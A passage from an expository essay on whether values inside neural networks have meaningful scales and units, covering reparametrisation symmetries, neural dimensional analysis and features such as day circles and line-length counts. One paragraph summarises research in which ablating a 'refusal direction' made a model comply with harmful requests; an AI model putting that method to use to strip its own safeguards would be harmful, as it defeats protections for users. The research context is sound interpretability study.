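which is the old one. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. If we multiply the query's coordinates by 10 and 0.5 and divide the key's by the same numbers, we get (10, 1) and (0.3, 2), whose dot product is also 5. The query's length has grown from 2.2 to 10, and the angle between query and key has grown from 45 to 76 degrees.

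Queries and keys allow such drastic changes because the head uses only their dot products. Many current models also encode each token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, a method called RoPE. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) repeats the calculation for this case. Each pair of coordinates can still be rotated, and it can be stretched in the queries if it is shrunk by the same factor in the keys. This factor can differ from pair to pair. RoPE therefore leaves less freedom, but lengths and angles remain arbitrary. A model that normalises its queries and keys separately would allow even less.

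An attention head's values can similarly change without affecting the head's output. No nonlinearity separates the values from the head's output weights, so adjusting those weights can undo any invertible linear change to the values. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) therefore proposes describing a head by two products that do not depend on the choice of coordinates, one of the query and key weights and one of the value and output weights.

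### A scale type for each site

At the end of the network, a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 102, 101 and 100. In a model with a separate table of output weights, adding the same vector u to every token's output weights adds u·h to every logit, where h is the network's final hidden vector. This amount can differ from one input to the next. So if "lorry" has a logit of 12 after one sentence and 15 after another, this alone doesn't show that the model gives it a higher probability in the second case. Differences between logits within one run are meaningful, because a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Measurement theorists call a scale with a fixed unit but no fixed zero a difference scale.

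The table gives the scale type of each site under the changes derived so far, counting the final probabilities as the output.

| Site | Free changes | Scale type | A meaningful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a neuron in its layer | Any reordering | Nominal | These two readings come from the same neuron |
| Value of a ReLU neuron | Multiplication by a positive constant | Ratio | It is twice as high on this input as on that one |
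| RMSNorm stream, gains absorbed | Rotation, reflection, common unit | Ratio for lengths, none for single coordinates | These two activations are 30 degrees apart |
| Query or key | Any invertible change, reversed in its partner | None for coordinates, lengths or angles | This query and this key have a dot product of 5 |
| Logit | The same shift for all tokens | Difference | This token's logit is 2 above that one's |
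| Attention weight or output probability | None | Absolute | It is 0.9 |

The function may fix even less than the table suggests, because all these changes keep the same method of calculation, and different methods can compute the same function. One of the two programs for stopping distance computes v² and 2a, while the other computes v/2 and v/a, and no change of unit turns the first pair into the second.

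A model's behavior does constrain its final-layer activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves, under assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, that if two models behave identically, an invertible linear change plus a shift turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. So whatever a linear probe can read from one final layer, another linear probe can read from the other, though angles and lengths may differ.

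### How far similarities can move

Researchers often measure how alike two activation vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a ReLU layer, it depends on the scale of each neuron, which is arbitrary. For example, the activations (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the second neuron's value by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the activations become (1, 10) and (1, 0), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.10.

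Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured such effects in trained networks. Cain multiplied the activations just before the final linear layer by an invertible matrix D and multiplied that layer's weights by D⁻¹. In a small network trained on Digits, a set of handwritten-digit images, every prediction stayed the same and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015. The cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.133 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the predictions also stayed the same, and the cosine similarity changed by 0.050 on average.

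Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. In the Digits network, the change replaced between one and two of the ten in a typical list, or about 16 per cent. Cain reports roughly 28 per cent, which is one minus the overlap of 0.72, where the overlap is the number of neighbours common to both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten with this overlap have about 8.4 neighbours in common, since 8.4/11.6 = 0.72. The result for CIFAR-10 was almost the same.

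The predictions had to stay the same because D⁻¹D cancels. The experiments estimate how much the similarities can change, which depends on the matrix. A pure rotation left the cosines in the CIFAR-10 network unchanged. A matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed them by 0.08 on average and gave 37 per cent of activations a new nearest neighbour. Cain chose these matrices himself, so his figures do not measure how much two separately trained networks would differ.

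The inserted matrix also gives the network more freedom than its original architecture allowed. If the preceding layer ends in a ReLU, its outputs can't be negative, but the matrix can make them negative. Cain acknowledges that his models are small and that residual streams and normalisation may restrict the choice of coordinates. For instance, a residual stream with RMSNorm allows only rotations and a common rescaling, which don't change the cosine between any two vectors.

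One remedy he suggests is to agree on standard coordinates. Whitening transforms the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. In the Digits network, the variances along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. If two versions of a network differ by an invertible matrix, whitening both leaves only a rotation between them, so their cosines agree. The result still depends on the inputs used to measure the variances. Yao and colleagues also cite an argument by Golechha and others that whitening can itself make directions nearly perpendicular, in which case the right angles would be little evidence of what the network has learned.

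### Saying which changes count

Yao and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a representation should specify what kind of object the claim concerns, how to compute that object, what the claim asserts about it, and which changes of coordinates merely redescribe it. They call the set of these changes the equivalence group. The verdict on the claim must be the same under every change in the group. The group must include every function-preserving change that the architecture allows at that point in the network, and researchers can add others.

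They then work out which common quantities remain meaningful under each group. As with Stevens's scales, allowing more changes leaves fewer meaningful quantities. Each row of the table includes everything from the rows above it.

| Changes that count as redescription | Quantities that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear change, and a shift | Number of independent directions; whether one subspace lies inside another |
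| Rotation, reflection, common rescaling, and a shift | Also angles and cosines between directions; nearest neighbours by distance; effective number of dimensions |
| Rotation, reflection, and a shift | Also lengths and distances; size of an intervention; reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

Whether a quantity is safe to report therefore depends on where it is measured. The angle between two directions in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm is safe to report once the norm's gains have been absorbed into the weights that follow, but the angle between two keys is not, because the weights can be changed in ways that alter that angle without changing what the network computes.

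Yao and colleagues' main example of a claim that mixes two standards is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues. Arditi's group averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector v. Adding v to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the component along v made it comply with harmful ones. The length of v matters when it is added, since adding (3, 4) moves an activation by 5 and adding (30, 40) moves it by 50. Removal depends only on the direction (0.6, 0.8), which both vectors share. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments as valid, but they criticize the paper for presenting them as evidence for a single object when one concerns a displacement and the other a direction. They argue that neither experiment alone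 establishes the combined conclusion.

This criticism affects the wording more than the findings. If someone rotated or rescaled the model's stream and then recalculated v, the new v would change in the same way as the activations, and both experiments would give exactly the same results. The function does not determine the number 5, so a paper that reported "refusal has a strength of 5" would be describing one set of weights.

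A related mistake is to use a probe's weights as a steering vector. Converting metres to centimetres makes lengths 100 times larger and prices per unit of length 100 times smaller. Likewise, if a coordinate is multiplied by 10, the steering vector's entry for it must be multiplied by 10 and the probe's weight divided by 10. If the probe and steering vector both start as (1, 1), they become (1, 0.1) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.2. Rotation changes both in the same way, so comparing them by cosine is reasonable in an RMSNorm stream but unreliable where coordinates can be stretched.

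### Preferred coordinates

One reply is that training is not equally likely to produce every equivalent network. Olah expects the ReLU to line features up with single neurons, and optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, can also favour particular axes. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. A simplified version that keeps only the signs turns a gradient of (3, 4) into a step along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), the step is along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step in both coordinate systems. With Adam, two equivalent networks can therefore train differently.

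*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) notes that the residual stream develops preferred axes in practice, and cites work that attributes them to Adam. RMSNorm's gains may also cause them. So a raw coordinate may be a better place to look for a feature than a random direction, even though rotating the stream would leave every output unchanged.

But preferred axes do not determine what each axis stands for. Oskin trained several 125-million-parameter transformers that differed only in their random seed. He matched pairs of them by the directions from which they read their final answers, then compared the directions in which their middle layers held concepts. These concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, close to the 91.4 degrees for random orientations. Repeating the measurement within one network gave about 20 degrees. He concludes that the seed determined this part of the organisation.

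Oskin also chose a random set of axes in advance and added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for using them. Seven of eight runs succeeded, and those networks adopted the chosen axes. Their scores on two language tests stayed within the range of ordinary networks, and their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5. The evidence is limited to one small design, and only five of his nine ordinary networks trained successfully, with the failures left out of his averages. Still, the result shows that a network of this kind can work about equally well in randomly chosen axes.

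Coordinates are more stable between models fine-tuned from the same base. Sweeney found that 96 to 100 per cent of the coordinates in such models kept the same position. Between separately trained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent had a match that was stable across different prompts. An engineer's notes on a base model's coordinates may therefore remain useful after fine-tuning, but she would have to start again with the next generation of the model.

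### One fixed set of weights

A more practical reply is that an engineer is debugging one network, whose weights don't change while she works. If it is network B from the opening example, the neuron's value is 12 at x = 1, and she needn't care that it would be 3 in network A. Similarly, the stopping-distance program would have worked in kilometres per hour with an adjusted formula, but nobody concludes that its speeds are meaningless.

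Yao and colleagues agree that the geometry of one set of weights is a fact about those weights, and their requirement allows researchers to study it. But a researcher drawing a more general conclusion has to show that the same geometry appears across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

Even an engineer working with only one network needs to track the order and signs of its internal coordinates when she adds weights trained on another version of it. Sweeney trained a small set of additional weights that let a Qwen2.5 model classify the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5 per cent accuracy. He then reordered the base model's coordinates and flipped some of their signs, without changing the function it computes. Accuracy was 94.4 per cent when he adjusted the additional weights for both changes, but 52.3 per cent when he adjusted them only for the new order,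 about the same as without the additional weights.

The engineer also has to read a value together with the weights that multiply it. If she replaces the 12 in network B with 3 because 3 was correct in network A, the output falls from 6 to 1.5. The neuron's contribution to the output is the same in both networks (3 × 2 = 12 × 0.5 = 6), so comparing contributions is safer than comparing raw values.

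For queries and keys, the fixed quantity is their dot product. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory during text generation by discarding some earlier tokens, chosen by the cosine similarity of their keys. They don't dispute that it works well in practice. But two networks that compute the same function can have different angles between their keys, so KeyDiff may discard different tokens in each. Their alternative measures the average squared change in attention score when one key replaces another. It selects the same tokens in both networks because it depends only on the keys' dot products with the queries.

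## Whether internal values have units

Rescaling the weights around a ReLU neuron can change its value from 3 to 12 without changing the network's output, so the value has no fixed unit. In an ordinary program, units let a reader know how large a quantity is and allow an automatic check that formulas combine quantities validly. Checking the formulas requires much less information than knowing how large a quantity is, and a 2026 proposal extends this kind of check to neural networks.

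### Dimensional consistency

Only quantities of the same kind can be added. A driver who takes t seconds to react travels vt before the brakes act, so the full stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 30 + 40 = 70 metres. If a programmer forgets to multiply the speed by the reaction time, the formula gives 20 + 40 = 60. With time measured in minutes, the speed becomes 1,200 metres per minute and the braking distance is still 40 metres, so the same formula gives 1,240. The car and the road haven't changed, so the formula must be wrong. The correct formula gives 70 metres whether time is in seconds or minutes.

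The argument of an exponential has to be a pure number, or dimensionless, because eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + …, and if x were a time, the series would add a number, a time and a squared time. A coasting car's speed might fall as v₀e^(−t/τ), where v₀ is its initial speed, t is the elapsed time and τ is a constant that is also a time. If τ is 20 seconds, the car keeps e^(−0.5) = 0.61 of its speed after 10 seconds, and converting both times to minutes doesn't change that fraction. If the exponent were just −t, the fraction would be 0.00005 in seconds and 0.85 in minutes.

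### Units as types

Kennedy (1996), in *Programming languages and dimensions*, observed that existing languages treated all numbers as dimensionless, and he designed a type system that tracks dimensions. A type is a label, such as "whole number" or "text", that a compiler uses to check a program before it runs. In Kennedy's system the label also records a number's dimension, and he showed that a program that passes the check cannot produce a dimension error while running.

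Microsoft's language F# offers such labels for units. According to Microsoft's *Units of Measure*, the compiler uses them to verify that arithmetic has the correct units. The braking program would look like this:

```
[<Measure>] type m
[<Measure>] type s
let v = 20.0<m/s>
let a = 5.0<m/s^2>
let d : float<m> = v * v / (2.0 * a)
```

The compiler divides m²/s² by m/s², gets m, and accepts the last line. It would reject v / (2.0 * a), and also a speed labelled 72 km/h, because neither result would be in metres. The blog post *Types for units of measure* criticises this strictness, since F# refuses to add 3 millimetres to 5 feet although both are lengths. The same strictness catches the speed in km/h, but no compiler can detect the error if the programmer labels the 72 as metres per second.

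NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between metric and English units. Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* argues that unit labels and an automatic check probably could have prevented the accident.

*Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) proved that the behaviour of a program with unit types does not depend on the units chosen. A function's type alone therefore determines how the function scales. If a function accepts a number in any unit and returns a result in the square of that unit, doubling the input must quadruple the output. For checking a program, then, a unit is a rule about rescaling, and such a rule can exist without physical units such as metres or seconds.

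### Units inside a network

The tokens of a language model have no physical units that its activations could inherit. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, therefore define a neural unit as the rule by which a tensor rescales when someone rescales the computation. (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as an activation or a table of weights.)

To use the definition, a researcher first declares which scales can vary independently and assigns each a positive factor, g₁ to g_K. A tensor x with exponents u₁ to u_K then changes to

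g₁^u₁ · g₂^u₂ ⋯ g_K^u_K · x.

Physical units follow the same pattern. Speed has exponent 1 for length and −1 for time. Changing metres to centimetres multiplies lengths by 100, and changing seconds to minutes divides times by 60, so 20 m/s becomes 20 × 100 × 60 = 120,000 centimetres per minute. A tensor is dimensionless if all its exponents are zero. An operation is unit-consistent if rescaling its inputs has the same effect as rescaling its output by the declared rule. Weights count as inputs too, so a table of weights that turns activations with unit A into activations with unit B has the unit B/A.

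The simplest declaration for a transformer has a single factor, which multiplies the residual stream.

### The rules

**Residual addition.** A layer adds its output r to the residual stream h, giving h′ = h + r, so r and h must have the same unit. Suppose h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), so the sum is (4, 4). If someone multiplies only h by 10, the layer still adds (1, 0), because its normalised input hasn't changed. The sum is then (31, 40), and r is a tenth as large relative to h as before. To keep the units consistent, the layer's output weights must carry the stream's unit, so that the same rescaling turns r into (10, 0) and the sum into (40, 40).

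Root-mean-square normalisation divides values by their root mean square, which removes their common scale and makes them dimensionless. If a trained gain follows, the output has the gain's unit.

**Attention.** The softmax exponentiates its inputs, so differences between attention scores must be dimensionless. The dot product of a query and a key has the unit of the query times the unit of the key. Standard transformers divide it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a query. Kim and colleagues divide it by

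τ = √d · s_Q · s_K,

where s_Q and s_K are the typical sizes of a query's and a key's coordinates. The standard formula is the special case in which both sizes are 1. If the queries become ten times larger, a score difference of 1 becomes 10 under the standard formula, and the ratio between two attention weights jumps from 2.7 to about 22,000. With the extra factor, s_Q grows tenfold as well and the ratio stays at 2.7.

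**Gates.** A ReLU's output has the same unit as its input. Functions such as the GELU and the sigmoid σ bend at fixed input values, so their inputs must be dimensionless. This matters for the gated MLPs in many language models, which multiply one list of values by another, the gate. The usual gate, a·σ(a), more than doubles when a positive a doubles, as does the GELU. The dimensionally consistent version replaces a with a/s, where s is the typical size of a, so doubling both a and s leaves the gate unchanged.

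**Losses.** Suppose a network predicts both a stopping distance and a stopping time, with squared errors of 4 m² and 1 s². With equal weights the total is 5. In centimetres, the first error is 40,000, and training would almost ignore the time. The rule gives each loss Lᵢ the weight

λᵢ = αᵢ/Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ is a typical size in the same unit as Lᵢ, and αᵢ is a pure number for how much the developer cares about that loss. With a typical size of 100 m², the distance term is 0.04 in metres and in centimetres. Kim and colleagues prove that when the units of the losses can vary independently, this is the only linear rule based on such sizes that makes the total independent of units. The usual loss of a language model, cross-entropy, is already dimensionless.

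If the loss is dimensionless, changing an activation's unit so that its value is multiplied by c divides its gradient by c. Comparing the raw gradients of two layers is therefore like comparing a price per metre with a price per foot. The product RMS(x) · RMS(∇ₓL) does not depend on the unit. If we replace the loss with the output, this product is 6 for the single neuron in the earlier networks A and B, which equals the neuron's contribution in both networks.

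If a weight is multiplied by 10 and the rest of the network is adjusted to keep its function the same, the weight's gradient falls to a tenth, but the equivalent update is ten times as large. Plain gradient descent would need a learning rate 100 times higher to make that update.

### Locating a mismatch

The declarations allow a check during training, which Kim and colleagues call Unit Violation Indices. The index for residual additions uses the size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream, α = RMS(r)/RMS(h). Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

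|log(α/α*)|, with α* = 1/√(2L),

where L is the number of blocks, each of which adds to the stream twice. In a model with 12 blocks, α* is 0.20. A contribution as large as the stream itself has an index of 1.59, and one of the target size has an index of 0. The target keeps the stream from growing too much: if all 2L contributions have this size and are perpendicular to the stream, its length grows by a factor of at most about 1.65 over the whole network.

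The attention index applies the same formula to the variance of a head's scores, with a target of 1. Three further indices measure how unevenly the gradient products, the relative weight updates and the inputs to the nonlinear functions are spread across the network. A high value shows the engineer which layer, head or kind of operation to examine.

In one deliberately harsh training run, a model that normalises its queries and keys had attention scores that stayed under control, but the size of its residual stream reached 160 to 330. Measuring the two separately showed that the problem was in the residual stream. In another test, the researchers stopped any run whose residual and attention indices added up to more than 2.79 early in training. Two conventional designs crossed this threshold and were stopped at step 100 of 1,220, so nobody knows whether they would have failed.

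The indices measure distance from a target the researchers chose. A high index gives an engineer reason to inspect that layer, but it doesn't prove there is an error. Kim and colleagues do not establish how closely the indices track a model's performance.

### Rescaling a trained network

Kim and colleagues also built the Gauge-Canonical Transformer (GCT) around the rules. It normalises the queries, keys and gate inputs, as well as the stream after every addition. They compared it with seven other designs of about 124 million parameters, including the earlier nGPT, which also keeps its stream at a fixed length. In each trained model, they multiplied the stream by a constant, either at the start or halfway through, without changing the weights.

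The table gives the loss after rescaling halfway through. A lower loss is better, and guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

| Design | No rescaling | Stream × 0.1 | Stream × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCT | 3.118 | 3.118 | 3.118 |
| nGPT | 3.119 | 3.119 | 3.119 |
| Conventional design with added scale corrections | 3.204 | 3.204 | 3.204 |
| GPT-2 style (Pre-LN) | 3.118 | 10.581 | 5.239 |
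| LLaMA style | 3.126 | 8.118 | 5.592 |
| Normalised queries and keys (QK-Norm) | 3.098 | 8.909 | 5.333 |
| Extra normalisation inside layers (NormFormer) | 3.139 | 10.153 | 5.370 |
| Trained scaling of each contribution (LayerScale) | 3.120 | 11.438 | 7.875 |

GCT and nGPT kept the same loss at every scaling factor from 0.01 to 100. The worst baseline's loss rose by 43.1 over that range. The conventional design with corrections failed at 0.01, where rescaling the stream at the start raised its loss by 1.4. Its corrections rely partly on stored estimates of typical sizes, which did not shrink with the stream.

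The unchanged losses confirm that the implementation works, but they were expected, since the output of a network that immediately divides a vector by its length cannot depend on that length. The baselines reveal more about ordinary transformers. Their stream has no fixed unit only in the sense that one can rescale everything added to it by the same factor without changing the output. The test rescaled only what was already in the stream, not what later layers added, so it changed the ratio of their lengths, and the baselines' losses show that these networks depend on that ratio.

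Removing the scale made little difference to performance in ordinary use. Averaged over three training runs, GCT's loss was 3.170, against 3.172 for the GPT-2 style and 3.147 for QK-Norm, the best of the eight. But magnitude can carry information. On noisy versions of small photographs, an image classifier built like GCT was 34.4 per cent accurate, against 37.5 per cent for a conventional one, although GCT did better on clean images. Kim and colleagues suggest that magnitude may help separate signal from noise. This explanation is uncertain, because on a second set of images GCT was slightly more accurate with noise too.

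### An audit of the weights

The rules also predict which tables of weights someone could multiply by a constant without changing the loss. If a table W produces x = Wu and the network then normalises x, the size of W cannot matter. The loss must therefore have zero slope as the whole table grows, which means that

⟨W, ∇_W L⟩ = 0,

where the brackets stand for multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding up the products.

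Kim and colleagues made a prediction for each kind of table in each of the eight designs, such as the query weights in QK-Norm. All 54 predictions were right, and so were all 34 for five models with a billion parameters. In the smaller models, the slopes predicted to be zero were at most 0.00000024. The slopes in the GPT-2, LLaMA and LayerScale designs, where the theory predicts no zeros, ranged from 0.0035 to 0.026. In QK-Norm, only the query and key weights had slopes of zero, while in GCT and nGPT every kind of table did.

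This shows that the analysis correctly tracks scale through real networks, but it isn't evidence about what the networks learned. The zeros follow from the architecture by a short proof, so an untrained network would have them too.

### Physics problems in different units

Physical units matter directly in physics-informed neural networks, which approximate physical fields such as the speed of a fluid at each place and time. One loss measures how far the network's output is from known values, and another measures how far it violates the equation that governs the field.

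Kim and colleagues used two standard problems, the Burgers equation for a fluid and the Helmholtz equation for waves. They expressed each field in three units, so that its numbers were 0.01, 1 or 100 times the original ones, a range of 10⁴. Their method weights the losses by the rule above and multiplies the network's output by a typical size of the field. Its worst relative error, averaged over five runs, was 0.015. (An error of 1 is what a network would score by predicting zero everywhere.)

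All five baselines did badly in at least one unit. With equal loss weights, the error on the Burgers problem was 0.014 in the original unit and 0.848 when the numbers were 100 times smaller. On the Helmholtz problem, the error reached 2.973 when the numbers were 100 times larger. Methods that adjust the weights during training also did badly in some units. One of them, uncertainty weighting, had an error of 0.002 on the Helmholtz problem in the original unit, lower than the new method's 0.015, but its error was 2.175 in the unit that gave the largest numbers.

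The experiment is weaker evidence for the rule for losses than it seems. Changing the unit of the field multiplies both losses by the same factor, so the rule never has to change the balance between them. In the Burgers problem, the two typical sizes are equal, so the rule gives the same balance as equal weighting. Most of the improvement there probably comes from rescaling the output, because a network whose outputs naturally lie near 1 does not easily produce values near 100. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that practical guides already recommend removing units before training, but none of their baselines did so.

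The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat its experiments. Its language models have at most a billion parameters and were all trained on the same collection of text. The paper also reports that GCT's stream still works when stored with fewer bits.

### Scale without a standard

A neural unit specifies how a value scales, but not whether the value measures distance, probability or politeness. In "20 m/s", the unit refers to a standard, one metre per second, and the number gives the speed as a multiple of that standard. A neural unit specifies how the number would change if the standard changed, but doesn't supply a standard.

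The check is therefore much weaker than the one in F#, where the compiler can tell a speed from a time because the programmer gave them different labels. In a transformer with a single factor for the stream, every direction in the stream has the same neural unit. If one direction tracks how polite a text is and another tracks how long it is, adding the two readings passes the check. GCT is a more extreme case because nearly everything inside it is dimensionless. The declarations come from the architecture, so they don't depend on what the network has learned.

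Physical units can enter a network from the outside. Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, first use dimensional analysis to turn the inputs into dimensionless quantities, and then train the model on those. In the stopping-distance example with a reaction time, the only independent dimensionless combination of v, a and t is z = at/v. Dimensional analysis then requires

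d = (v²/a) · f(z),

so a network has to learn only the function f of one variable, which in this case is z + 1/2. For the car above, z is 0.375, f(z) is 0.875, and d is 80 × 0.875 = 70 metres. If someone converts all the inputs to feet and minutes, z stays the same and the answer comes out in feet.

This guarantees that the network's predictions respect the units of the measurements, which the neurons of a language model cannot do. It would not catch a speed of 72 km/h entered as 72 m/s, because the network would compute a different z. It also does not give units to the hidden layers. The network that learns f receives a pure number and returns one, and the values it computes in between are as unlabelled as those in any other network.

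## Quantities that can be read out of language models

Values inside a language model can track definite quantities even though nobody labelled them. In a few cases, researchers have found the activations that represent a date, a character count or a written number, decoded the quantity from them, and changed the model's output by changing them. These cases are the best evidence that some internal values are meaningful numbers. In most of them, the model represents the number as a position on a curve, not as the value of a single coordinate.

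### What makes a representation linear

Researchers often state the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that every feature has its own direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), research notes from the company's interpretability team, Olah writes that this wording combines the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He and his colleagues had used the wording themselves, but he now uses "linear representation" only for the second claim, which has two parts. First, features combine by addition, so the activation for a polite German text is the sum of a vector for German and a vector for politeness. Second, a feature's intensity scales its vector, so if the text becomes twice as polite, the politeness vector doubles in length and keeps its direction.

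Neither part limits a feature to one dimension. Suppose a network places the days of the week at equal steps around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The angle gives the day and the length gives the intensity, so (2, 0) is a stronger Monday. If a third coordinate holds politeness, adding a politeness vector leaves the day unchanged. The day is a two-dimensional feature, but its representation is linear.

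A circle like this can represent only one day at a time. The sum of Monday and Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points in exactly the same direction as Tuesday. The rule about addition still holds, because it concerns different features, and Monday and Wednesday are two values of the same feature.

Each day still has a direction, so a linear probe for Monday works. Along the direction (1, 0), the probe gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values for the other days. Olah points out that successful probes and steering vectors therefore support linearity whether or not features are one-dimensional. But a researcher with only the Monday probe can't tell that the days lie on a circle.

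### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that point in similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounts for. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around one circle and the months around another. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. Another direction tracked intensity and set the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

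Two separate features can look like one two-dimensional feature on a plot. Latitude and longitude, for example, make a flat map, but each could vary without the other. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, a point with a first coordinate of 1 must have a second coordinate of 0.

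They then tested whether the models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to the point on the circle for another day. They set everything outside the circle to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a run with the other day. They calculated the new point from a formula, placing day number α at

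(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

so they could write a day into the model as well as read one out. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, the day that Mistral acted on depended on the angle.

The circle seems to represent times between the days. In Mistral, the activation for "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday.

A statement about positions on the circle can also pass the test for meaningfulness. Rotating the residual stream turns the whole circle, so Monday's coordinates change, but Tuesday stays about a seventh of a turn from Monday. An engineer needs labelled examples to locate Monday, much as someone with an unmarked thermometer needs melting ice and boiling water to mark the scale. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they don't know whether such features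 are rare or their method missed them.

### Counting the characters in a line

Many emails, court rulings and source files wrap their text at a fixed width. A language model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Suppose lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word takes 10 characters, so it doesn't fit and the next token should be a line break. To predict the break, the model needs the current character count, the line width, the difference between them and the length of the next word, but its input is only a list of tokens, without character counts.

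Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

The researchers first looked for the character count in a dictionary of ten million features, which they had trained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They averaged each feature's activation at each count and found ten features whose activation rises and falls smoothly as the count grows. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths narrow the count down further.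 The ranges are wider at higher counts.

They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer separately for each count from 1 to 150. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among these 150 averages, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a single twisting curve. (The figure is for the averages only. Averaging removes most of what else the stream carries, such as the meaning of the words, so six directions do not hold 95 per cent of the stream's contents.)

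On this account, the position along the curve gives the character count, and the distance from zero gives the model's confidence in it. The 150 averages mark character counts along the curve, so a researcher can estimate the count for a new activation by finding the nearest point on the curve, with a typical error of about five characters.

When a count is stored along a curve, the vectors for different counts can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions. A straight line, with the vector growing by a fixed amount for each character, would be simpler but would work badly, according to Gurnee and colleagues. If the steps were large enough to tell 41 from 42, the vector for 150 would be enormous. Normalisation would also remove most of the difference in length.

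### Comparing the count with the width

The curve also lets the model compare the current count with the line width. The model stores the width of each line on the line-break token that ends it. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compute their queries from the current count and their keys from the stored width. Their weights rotate the curve for counts relative to the curve for widths, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width.

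In a simplified version with two coordinates, suppose each character turns the vector by 2 degrees, so a count of 40 lies at 80 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that turns the count by another 20 degrees aligns the two vectors, and their dot product is 1, the maximum. A count of 20 ends up at 60 degrees, and its dot product with the same width is 0.77. A count of 70 and a width of 80 give 1 again, so one head can detect when 10 characters remain, whatever the width.

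With a single coordinate, the attention head could only multiply the character count by the line width. A count of 40 and a width of 50 would give 2,000, and so would a count of 20 and a width of 100, although the first line has 10 characters left and the second has 80.

The network's function determines the dot product, which depends mainly on the number of characters remaining. One head isn't enough to measure this number, since the first boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters. Other heads respond most strongly at other counts, and the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes every count in the relevant range.

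Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining on the line, i, with the length of the next word, j. These quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. The word fits if i − j is at least zero, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. For "aluminum", i is 8 and j is 10, so the line should break. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given a random place where the line breaks and a random place where it doesn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because the model doesn't always predict the right next word.

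### Changing the count

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's six directions from one early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. Removing six random directions had no such effect.

In a more precise test, they changed the count in the "aluminum" example from 42 to another number c. They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for c:

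h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

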